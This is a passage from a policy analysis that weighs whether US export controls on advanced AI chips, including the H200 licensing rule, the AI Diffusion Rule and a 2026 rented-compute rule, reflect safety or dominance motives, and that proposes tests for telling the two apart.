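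The H200 rule shows the clearest signs of a dominance motive, and its details make the 25% tariff look central. BIS offers case-by-case review only for chips exported to China from the United States. If Nvidia shipped the same chip directly from Taiwan, BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence. The route makes no difference to what a Chinese buyer can do with the chip, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* concludes that the more favourable review appears to be tied to the tariff, which applies to chips that pass through the United States. The rule also requires testing in an American laboratory, which is another reason for sending chips through the United States, but BIS could have approved independent laboratories in Taiwan.

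The rule also keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' offices outside China. A Chinese company would therefore have a better chance of getting H200s approved for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore, even though the Chinese government could more easily seize the chips in Shanghai. BIS may have wanted to stop companies from using foreign offices to get around the volume cap, which counts only shipments to China and Macau. However, BIS also wrote that its conditions, including the cap, should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States".

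Other conditions protect American customers. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that only chips already on sale in the United States qualify. This requirement stops chipmakers from designing a special product just below the limits, and it could serve safety as well as dominance.

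The AI Diffusion Rule is harder to classify. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes its aim as giving access to companies and countries willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations". That is a condition on conduct, although meeting it would not have freed every company from limits. Some of the basic security duties for verified users were not due to start until January 2026, eight months after most of the rule, according to JD Supra (2025). The delay probably gave companies time to improve their buildings, so it is weak evidence of indifference to security.

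Different parts of the November 2026 rule suggest different priorities. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its limit on rented compute on the grounds that a data centre could train or run advanced models. The rule also exempts recommendation systems, a commercially important business that an official who wanted to hurt Chinese companies in general would have had good reason to restrict. But it also exempts American companies in the five listed countries, as an official seeking dominance would. It may therefore be better to judge the motives behind particular clauses than to judge the rule as a whole.

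FlexHEG does well on these tests partly because no government has yet had to use it. If the United States required the chips only in foreign data centres and kept the keys, FlexHEG would fail the tests on nationality, equal duties and outside review.

### Can a sincere safety policy fail?

Officials who care only about safety may have good reasons to fail some of the tests, such as a need for secrecy. If a spy told them that a laboratory was using rented chips to design a biological weapon, publishing the evidence could expose the spy. Under trade law, Article XXI also lets a country withhold information when it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security. However, secrecy is a good reason to avoid only public review, because judges or legislators with security clearance could still examine the evidence in private.

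Speed can also matter, and BIS's worry about stockpiling in 2022 was plausible. Officials can handle such an emergency by issuing a rule at once that expires after, say, six months unless they justify it to a reviewer. But the need for speed in 2022 does not explain why BIS has not said, four years later, what would end the controls.

Discrimination by country is the hardest case. A Chinese cloud company might have to give the Chinese army computing power however well it guarded its buildings, so its nationality is relevant to the danger. The WTO panel accepted restrictions that Russia had aimed at Ukraine, so trade law does not rule out such discrimination either. The test on conduct should therefore let officials consider nationality when they can show how it adds to the danger, which is easier to show for China than for an ally such as Portugal.

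These objections make some failures less informative. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 80% of safety-first officials and 90% of dominance-first officials would avoid outside review. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that safety came first would lower it only to 47% after seeing officials avoid review (a likelihood ratio of 0.89).

### Could a dominance policy pass?

Officials who know the tests can draft a rule to pass them. BIS could have added a paragraph on biological weapons to the H200 rule without affecting any sales. It could also exempt a few unimportant uses, or promise an annual review that never leads to changes.

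Other tests would require a government that wanted dominance to give up much of what it wanted from the control. It would have to refuse a quarter of the revenue from chip sales to China, let a careful Malaysian company buy chips as easily as an American one, and accept that a reviewer might overrule it. If it did all this, its motive would matter less to the countries subject to the control, because the control would affect them much as a sincere safety policy would.

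Even if the written conditions were the same for every country, officials could still favour allies when they decide on individual licences. BIS could approve a Japanese company's application and refuse an equally secure Indonesian company's. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because US law generally keeps licence applications confidential. BIS could publish anonymised decisions with each applicant's country, intended use and security measures, so that researchers could compare similar applicants from different countries. A large gap in approval rates that security could not explain would be better evidence of motive than the text of any rule.
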